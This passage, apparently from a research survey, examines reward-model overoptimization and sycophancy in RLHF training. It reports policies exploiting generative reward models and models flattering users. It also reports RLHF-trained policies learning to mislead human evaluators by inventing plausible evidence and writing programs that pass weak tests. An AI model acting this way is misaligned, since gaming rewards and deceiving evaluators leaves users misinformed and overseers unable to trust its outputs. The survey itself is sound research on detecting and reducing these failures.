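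Using a 52B model as the judge may have favoured the policies trained with the other 52B model, since models of the same size may make similar mistakes. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that reward models trained on the two halves of the data could fail in the same way. For example, if the labellers in both halves preferred confident answers, both reward models would learn to reward confidence. They also limited answers to 32 tokens in these experiments, so the policies had little opportunity to exploit a preference for length.

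### Different benchmarks peak at different times

Ivison and colleagues tested the effect of weakening the KL penalty with their 13B and 70B UltraFeedback reward models. With the 13B model, overall benchmark performance dropped sharply as the penalty coefficient fell. With the 70B model, lower coefficients did less harm, and performance at those coefficients was better than with the 13B model.

This is what we would expect from Gao and colleagues' results if weakening the penalty has a similar effect to stopping training later. But Ivison and colleagues did not put the two reward models' scores on a common scale. If the 70B model's scores have a narrower spread, the same penalty constrains the policy more, which could explain part of the model's apparent robustness.

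The team also continued PPO with the 70B UltraFeedback reward model for three passes through the prompts, instead of the usual one.

| Benchmark | Change during three passes |
|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | Kept rising |
| GSM8K | Peaked after one pass, then fell |
| IFEval | Peaked after half a pass, then fell |
| MMLU | Hardly changed |

The policy was still improving on AlpacaEval while getting worse at arithmetic and at following explicit constraints. GPT-4 supplied both the AlpacaEval grades and the preference labels used to train the reward model. Because GPT-4's preferences don't fully cover those two skills, a reward model can predict the preferences accurately and still make the policy worse at both. A larger reward model trained on the same labels would not necessarily prevent this.

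### Different kinds of reward

Shen and colleagues found that the type of reward also affected how long training remained useful. They tracked test scores for tasks with three kinds of reward:

| Source of reward | Test scores during training |
|---|---|
| Answer checker | Improved throughout |
| Generative reward model with a known solution | Improved until about step 2,800 |
| Scalar reward model, or a generative one without a known solution | Improved until about step 2,100, then fell |

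Each kind of reward applied to different tasks, so the order may partly reflect the tasks. Creative writing, for instance, had no known solutions. A fair comparison would use all three kinds of reward on the same mathematics problems.

The team found signs in the scores that the policy was exploiting the generative reward model. A score above 0.5 meant that the model preferred the policy's answer to the reference answer, and answers to about 90 per cent of newly collected prompts scored above 0.5. When the researchers read the answers, they found that many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the references. Exploitation was most frequent and severe among the highest-scoring answers.

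They then kept only the lowest-scoring tenth of the new prompts and added it to the original prompts. With these prompts, performance kept improving between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the baseline levelled off. The choice of prompts can therefore delay the peak even when the reward model's size stays the same.

### Retraining the reward model

Another way to delay the peak is to retrain the reward model on the policy's latest answers. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to k equal rounds of training, with a new reward model in each. If α and β stay the same and the distances d add up, the final gold reward rises by

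β · d · log k

In the earlier example, the small proxy peaks at 0.90. Covering the same distance in two rounds would raise this to 1.52, above the large proxy's single-round peak of 1.34. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because short rounds use the part of the curve near the starting point, where the formula is least reliable.

Bai and colleagues have more direct evidence that retraining helps. They compared two 52B policies whose reward models were trained on equal amounts of data, about 44,000 comparisons. One dataset came from the early models, and the other also included answers chosen by best-of-N and answers from policies already trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the more varied dataset. They did not compare retraining with using a larger reward model.

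### Tests on newer models

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for a rule describing the effect of training data, which Gao and colleagues had not found. Their gold reward model was a 70B Nemotron model, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers from a 4B Qwen3 policy. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-N reached with N up to 8,192.

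At every proxy size, this peak closely followed

a + b · √(log M)

where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted constants. By this formula, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes from roughly the first 10,000. The exact shape is less certain for the 0.6B proxies, where a straight line in log M fitted almost equally well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992).

The team enlarged the data set by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest set covered only two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the gain probably came from the greater variety of prompts.

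Aouad and colleagues also proved an upper limit in a simplified model:

gain in gold reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the allowed KL divergence, σ is the standard deviation of gold rewards across answers, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithmic term, increasing it further can't raise the limit. The largest useful KL divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

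This limit does not depend on reward model size, because the proof covers every possible way of using the comparisons. But in the simplified model, the quality of each answer is independent of all the others, so the comparisons give no information about answers that were not compared. Real reward models also use what they learned in pretraining to score new answers, and a larger model may do this better.

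The experiments used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates training with a KL penalty, but no reinforcement learning. The paper reports how well the formula fits at each proxy size but shows the gold rewards only as graphs. The study is therefore good evidence that more data has diminishing returns, but it does not retest the earlier finding that, in reinforcement learning, β falls as the reward model gets larger.

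The reinforcement learning formula also fits some training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to DPO and related methods, with GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold reward. The best-of-N formula, a quadratic in d, had a similar error, so these data do not favour either formula. Smaller policies relied more on simple features such as length.

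*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) suggests that how much KL divergence is safe depends on the model as well as the reward. When Pythia models were trained without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the 2.8B model overoptimised severely, while the 1B and 6.9B models reached similar KL divergences without immediate collapse. This differs from Gao and colleagues' result for two policy sizes, but they also used a different training objective.

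Changing the algorithm can also help without a larger reward model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) introduces a method that accounts for which answers fall outside the reward model's training range. With this method, the gold reward rose consistently at all three proxy reward model sizes in the study.

### Choosing where to stop a comparison

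Comparing reward models of different sizes after the same amount of policy training can misstate the larger model's benefit. Early in training, the comparison can understate the benefit because the smaller model's errors may not have harmed the policy much yet. Late in training, it can overstate the benefit because a developer using the smaller model would have stopped sooner.

Ivison and colleagues' 5-point gain on GSM8K with the larger reward model may partly depend on when they stopped training. They stopped both runs after one pass, which was when GSM8K scores peaked in the longer run with the 70B reward model. They did not publish a similar curve for the 13B reward model. If GSM8K scores with that model peaked earlier or later, the gap between the two best scores would be less than 5 points. On AlpacaEval 2, scores with the 70B reward model were still rising after one pass, so stopping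 then may have understated its benefit.

Razin and colleagues showed that a reward model with higher reward variance can move the policy further in each step, so giving both runs the same number of steps does not make them equivalent. It is more informative to save the policy throughout each run and plot an independent measure of quality against KL divergence. The developer can then compare the best version from each run, chosen using prompts that are not in the final test so that lucky scores don't inflate the result. If the planned training run is short, the comparison should stop at that length too, because greater resistance to overoptimization after that point would bring no benefit.

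## Errors in human judgement that a larger reward model cannot fix

In the overoptimization experiments, a gold reward model supplied both the labels and the final grades, so the labels were correct by definition. In ordinary RLHF, the labels come from people, or from models that imitate people, and can be wrong.

Alignment training is meant to produce a policy that is honest, harmless and helpful in ways that people would endorse on reflection. Three kinds of error can get in the way:

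- Label error: the labels favour answers that people would reject after careful thought.
- Fitting error: the reward model's scores do not reproduce the labels.
- Policy error: the trained policy does not give the answers that the reward model scores highest.

A larger reward model directly reduces only fitting error. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards that make this easier to see. (This team is separate from the one behind *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, whose first author is also named Wen.) R\* is the reward an answer truly deserves, R_human is the rating people give it, and R_train is the score used in training. The total error in the training score is then

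R_train − R\* = (R_human − R\*) + (R_train − R_human)

The first bracket is label error and the second is fitting error. The two can have opposite signs and partly cancel, in which case reducing the fitting error makes the total error larger.

### A labeller who prefers confident mistakes

Suppose a policy answers a certain kind of hard question correctly but cautiously 80 per cent of the time, and wrongly but confidently the other 20 per cent. A labeller shown one answer of each kind picks the wrong one 70 per cent of the time. A reward model that fits these labels perfectly scores the wrong answer higher by log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. One that fits them loosely leaves a smaller gap. With a KL penalty coefficient of 0.5, the exact solution of the RLHF objective gives the following results.

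| Predicted chance that the labeller picks the wrong answer | Score gap | Confident wrong answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (preference not learned) | 0 | 20% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 27% |
| 65% | 0.62 | 46% |
| 70% (perfect fit) | 0.85 | 58% |

The reward model that best fits the labeller's choices trains the worst policy, and the usual tests would not reveal this. The labeller prefers the wrong answer in 70 per cent of pairs, so the best-fitting model has a pairwise accuracy of 70 per cent on new pairs from the same labeller. A reward model that always scored the correct answer higher would have an accuracy of 30 per cent.

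The labeller's mistakes would do less harm if they were less frequent. If this labeller picked the confident wrong answer only 40 per cent of the time, a reward model that fit the labels perfectly would score the correct answer higher, and training would cut the wrong answers from 20 to 10 per cent.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) extends this reasoning to prompts with many possible answers. It studies sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. For a prompt that contains a false belief, let P be the probability that labellers prefer a given answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects them. The paper defines bias, B, as the average of log(P/(1 − P)) over all such pairs of answers. If the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, a perfectly fitted reward model gives agreeing answers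 a higher average score than correcting ones exactly when B is positive.

The average reward can favour correction even when labellers prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose there is one correcting answer and ten equally likely agreeing ones. Labellers choose each of nine agreeing answers over the correction 60 per cent of the time, and the tenth, which is absurd, 1 per cent of the time. B is then about −0.09, so the average reward slightly favours correction.

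For a reward model that fits imperfectly, Shapira and colleagues prove that

average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

Here ε is the average error in the reward model's predicted probabilities on these pairs, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With B = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the right-hand side is positive when ε is below 0.08. A close enough fit therefore guarantees that the reward has the same bias as the labellers. By the same reasoning, if labellers favour corrections, a close enough fit guarantees that the reward favours them too.

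The average gap determines which way the policy moves only when optimization is weak. Under strong optimization, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can outweigh it.

### Sycophancy in labels and reward models

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this bias in Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then used those features to predict the human choice with a logistic regression. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although no single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

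The regression predicted 71.3 per cent of held-out choices, about the same as Anthropic's 52B reward model, which predicted 72 per cent. The regression relied on GPT-4 to read the answers, so the full system still included a large model. But the result suggests that a short list of general qualities captures most of what a very large reward model could learn from these labels.

Sharma and colleagues then tested crowdworkers and the reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, on 266 common misconceptions. After a user stated a misconception, one answer corrected it with an explanation and a sycophantic answer agreed with it persuasively. Crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The reward model also usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45 per cent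 of the time. When the correction had no explanation, the reward model scored the sycophantic answer higher 95 per cent of the time, which may partly reflect a preference for detail.

This was a severe test, because the team had used another reward model to pick each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts. The crowdworkers also had no internet access and could not check the facts.

A further experiment helps to separate the policy's errors from the reward model's. The team instructed a policy to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 answers to each misconception and kept the one that the Claude 2 reward model scored highest. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75 per cent of the kept answers were sycophantic. This fell to about 25 per cent when an ideal judge picked a truthful answer wherever there was one. The remaining 25 per cent is policy error, since the policy apparently never wrote a correction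 to those misconceptions. The 50-point difference is due to the reward model, but the experiment does not show how much of it came from the labels and how much from the model fitting them poorly.

Shapira and colleagues found the problem in other reward models too. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave agreeing answers the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. As N increased, best-of-N selection made the policy more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. The effect of optimization therefore depends on the mix of prompts, which may explain why Sharma and colleagues found that only some forms of sycophancy rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning.

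### Answers that mislead their evaluators

Label error can also grow during training, as the policy learns to make mistakes that people overlook. Wen and colleagues measured this by comparing human judgements with known correct answers before and after PPO. The tasks were to answer questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, with an argument for each answer, and to write programs for difficult algorithmic problems.

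The reading task had 35 evaluators, who had three minutes per question. The programming task had 10, all students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The last two columns of the table show results before and after PPO.

| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
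|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. The reading questions had two options, so an error rate of 58.5 per cent is worse than guessing. After PPO, the policy was better at inventing plausible evidence and arguing consistently for a wrong option. Its programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests evaluators wrote. In one example, an incorrect program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The original policy's program passed 58.3 per cent of the full set but failed the evaluator's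 first test.

The programming result is the clearest evidence that increasing reward model size has limits, because it involved no learned reward model. Wen and colleagues chose the two-test reward to imitate their evaluators, who typically wrote two or three simple tests. The reward's correlation with a human judgement was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two human judgements, so a larger reward model trained to predict those judgements could hardly have matched them much better. The harm arose because a program can pass simple tests and still be incorrect.

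In the reading task, a better reward model might have helped, since the original's errors may have come from poor fit as well as from the labellers' mistakes. PPO itself did not cause the problem, because when the team trained policies on the known correct answers instead, correctness improved and the remaining mistakes misled evaluators far less often.

The evaluators made errors on programs from the trained policy despite spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. Tighter or looser time limits might change the results, but the study did not test this.

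### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too sycophantic. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this reward had weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

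This can happen even if each reward model fits its data perfectly. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.5 lower than a frank one, while the reward based on thumbs data scores it 0.8 higher. If the primary reward has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs reward 0.2, the flattering answer scores 0.24 lower overall. With weights of 0.5 each, it scores 0.15 higher. A larger model of the thumbs data would predict more accurately which answers users like, but the developer would still have to decide how much weight to give it.

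OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness. A small group of users liked the new model, and the standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and released the model anyway.

These accounts are OpenAI's early explanation, not experimental results. OpenAI said that user feedback likely had an effect and that several changes may have contributed. It did not report reward weights, reward model sizes, or results from training without the thumbs data.

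### Sycophancy that begins elsewhere

More recent studies suggest that preference labels are a smaller cause of sycophancy than these examples imply. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement in three sets of human preferences. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5 per cent of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9 per cent, a difference of 10.6 points. The difference was 8.6 points for Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 for Community Alignment, a set of comparisons by annotators in five countries. The difference was often largest where the user was right.

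However, the difference rose to 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena when a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In Community Alignment it was −2.3 points, so annotators there slightly favoured less agreeable answers. Label error therefore depends on who labels the answers, what they are asked to judge and which claims they see. The team examined the labels but did not train policies on them.

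*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three open models after each stage of training, using three benchmarks. In all nine comparisons, sycophancy after supervised fine-tuning was already at least 92 per cent of its level after preference training. Preference training raised it in four comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. All three models learned from preference pairs through DPO or a related method, so the study does not cover PPO with a separate reward model.

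Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that the stage at which sycophancy appears depends on its kind. Pretrained models already shifted toward an answer that the prompt attributed to a user or a professor. They mostly kept a correct answer when the user merely objected to it, but after supervised fine-tuning, models often gave it up. Preference training then reduced this behaviour in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2, another Ai2 model.

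These findings do not rule out that the reward model is partly responsible for sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues point out that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should remove it during reinforcement learning, whatever its origin. A reward model trained on labels that are nearly neutral about sycophancy does little to train it out of the policy, and a larger reward model would reproduce that neutrality.

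### Whether size makes a judge less sycophantic

The evidence on size comes mostly from language models rather than reward models, and it is mixed. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports that Google's larger PaLM models repeated users' opinions more often. Yao and colleagues tested Llama and Qwen models of up to 72B parameters and found that a suggested answer influenced the models' responses about as much at every size.

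*SycoPhantasy* (2026) is closer to reward modelling because it tested small vision-language models as scorers of fantasy characters. Larger scorers were much less sycophantic, with a correlation of −0.96 between size and sycophancy (p = 0.002). These figures imply that the paper tested only about six models. Size had a weaker correlation of −0.74 with a second measure, the mismatch between the score and the visual evidence, and this was not statistically significant.

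None of these studies trained reward models of several sizes on the same preference labels, as a direct test would require. Shapira and colleagues found similar rates of bias toward agreement across different reward models, but did not isolate the effect of size.

There is still a good case for larger reward models, which depended less on style and were better at detecting planted errors in the *WorldPM* experiments. Some apparent label errors may instead come from a reward model's failure to fit the labels. Suppose a labeller always picks the correct answer, and the correct answer is also the more confident one in 80 per cent of pairs. A small reward model that can detect confidence but not correctness will match 80 per cent of the labels and reward confident mistakes in the rest. A larger model that can detect correctness may remove the problem, because the labels are all correct.

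A larger reward model might correct some real label errors, as Bai and colleagues' largest one seems to have done. In Sharma and colleagues' study, crowdworkers judged easy misconceptions more reliably than hard ones. A reward model with enough knowledge could learn from the easy cases that labellers usually prefer true answers, then apply this to the hard ones. But this works only if the reward model does not also learn when labellers tend to be fooled, which a larger model is better able to do.

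A developer can find out which is happening by asking experts to relabel a sample of the pairs, with as much time and information as they need, and then comparing the small and large reward models on the pairs where the experts disagree with the original labels. If the larger model ranks more of them as the experts did, its size is helping to overcome label error, whereas if it ranks fewer that way, it is learning the labellers' mistakes more faithfully.

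In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, a larger reward model barely changed the trained policies' safety and raised their truthfulness by a few points at most.

### Changing what the judge is asked

Developers can also change the standard a reward model applies without changing its size. Sharma and colleagues did this by starting each conversation that the Claude 2 reward model scored with a user asking for truthful answers and the assistant agreeing. In best-of-N tests, this made the answers it chose consistently less sycophantic, and it required no new labels or parameters. The reward model still performed much worse than the ideal judge, so it still lacked some of the knowledge it needed.

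A more detailed approach is to write a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model applies to each answer. A rubric makes the intended standard explicit, so people can inspect and correct it. The risk of label error then lies in the wording of a few sentences rather than in thousands of individual choices.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested that risk. They chose 20 attractive values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. Claude Opus wrote two rubrics for each, one emphasising the value and one favouring its opposite. The instructions did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony included the line "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

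The team trained a 3B Llama policy with GRPO under each rubric. After 1,000 steps, the policies gave inappropriate agreement on the following share of test prompts:

| Rubric | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Emphasised the value | 39.9% |
| Neutral | 37.9% |
| Favoured the opposite | 36.9% |

Each of the 20 values had a higher rate under the rubric that emphasised it. The average gap between the paired rubrics grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000, with no sign of levelling off. The gap for supportiveness reached 6.0 points.

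These values were chosen to reveal the problem, and 20 values picked at random produced gaps in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that a well-meant rubric can increase sycophancy, but not that rubrics usually do. Rubrics that favoured the opposite value helped little, reducing inappropriate agreement by only about a point compared with the neutral rubric.

The same risk applies when a model judges answers by broad written principles. Shapira and colleagues see this approach as a way to avoid inheriting labellers' biases, and Claude 2's reward model already learned harmlessness from AI judgements. But a principle such as "be supportive" needs interpreting, and if a principle is badly worded, a more capable judge that follows it more closely will not necessarily give better rewards.

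### Helping people judge

Combining several people's labels, like taking the majority of a generative reward model's verdicts, helps only when most of the labels are right. If five labellers each independently have a 40 per cent chance of judging a question correctly, their majority is right only 32 per cent of the time.

Labellers therefore need better information, as well as more opinions, to judge misleading answers. They could have more time, access to sources, or critiques in which a language model points out possible mistakes. Wen and colleagues list critiques, test generation and debate among the promising methods, but note that most studies of these methods had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. Critiques can also be wrong or mislead labellers, so a useful test would measure how often they lead labellers to reject correct answers as well as how often they expose mistakes.

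They tried to detect misleading programs automatically by training a classifier on the policy's internal activations. This method had identified flawed programs from a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on programs from the policy trained with ordinary RLHF.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who label answers to their own prompts may reward answers that agree with their misconceptions. They suggest that independent labellers would do this less, but they did not test either idea.

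Where a known answer exists, an answer checker avoids many of these problems. For other cases, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief:

corrected reward = reward − λ · A

A is 1 if the answer agrees and 0 otherwise. They derive the smallest λ that stops training from making the policy more sycophantic than it was at the start. In the earlier example of the confident wrong answer, the same method would give a penalty of 0.85, which exactly cancels the labeller's bias and brings the error rate back from 58 to 20 per cent.

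The penalty requires reliable detection of both agreement and false beliefs, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with it, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. Their rule also only prevents preference training from increasing sycophancy. If most sycophancy is already present before preference training, as Yang and colleagues found, the smallest penalty that prevents an increase would leave most of it in place. Removing it would take a larger penalty or changes to the earlier training data.
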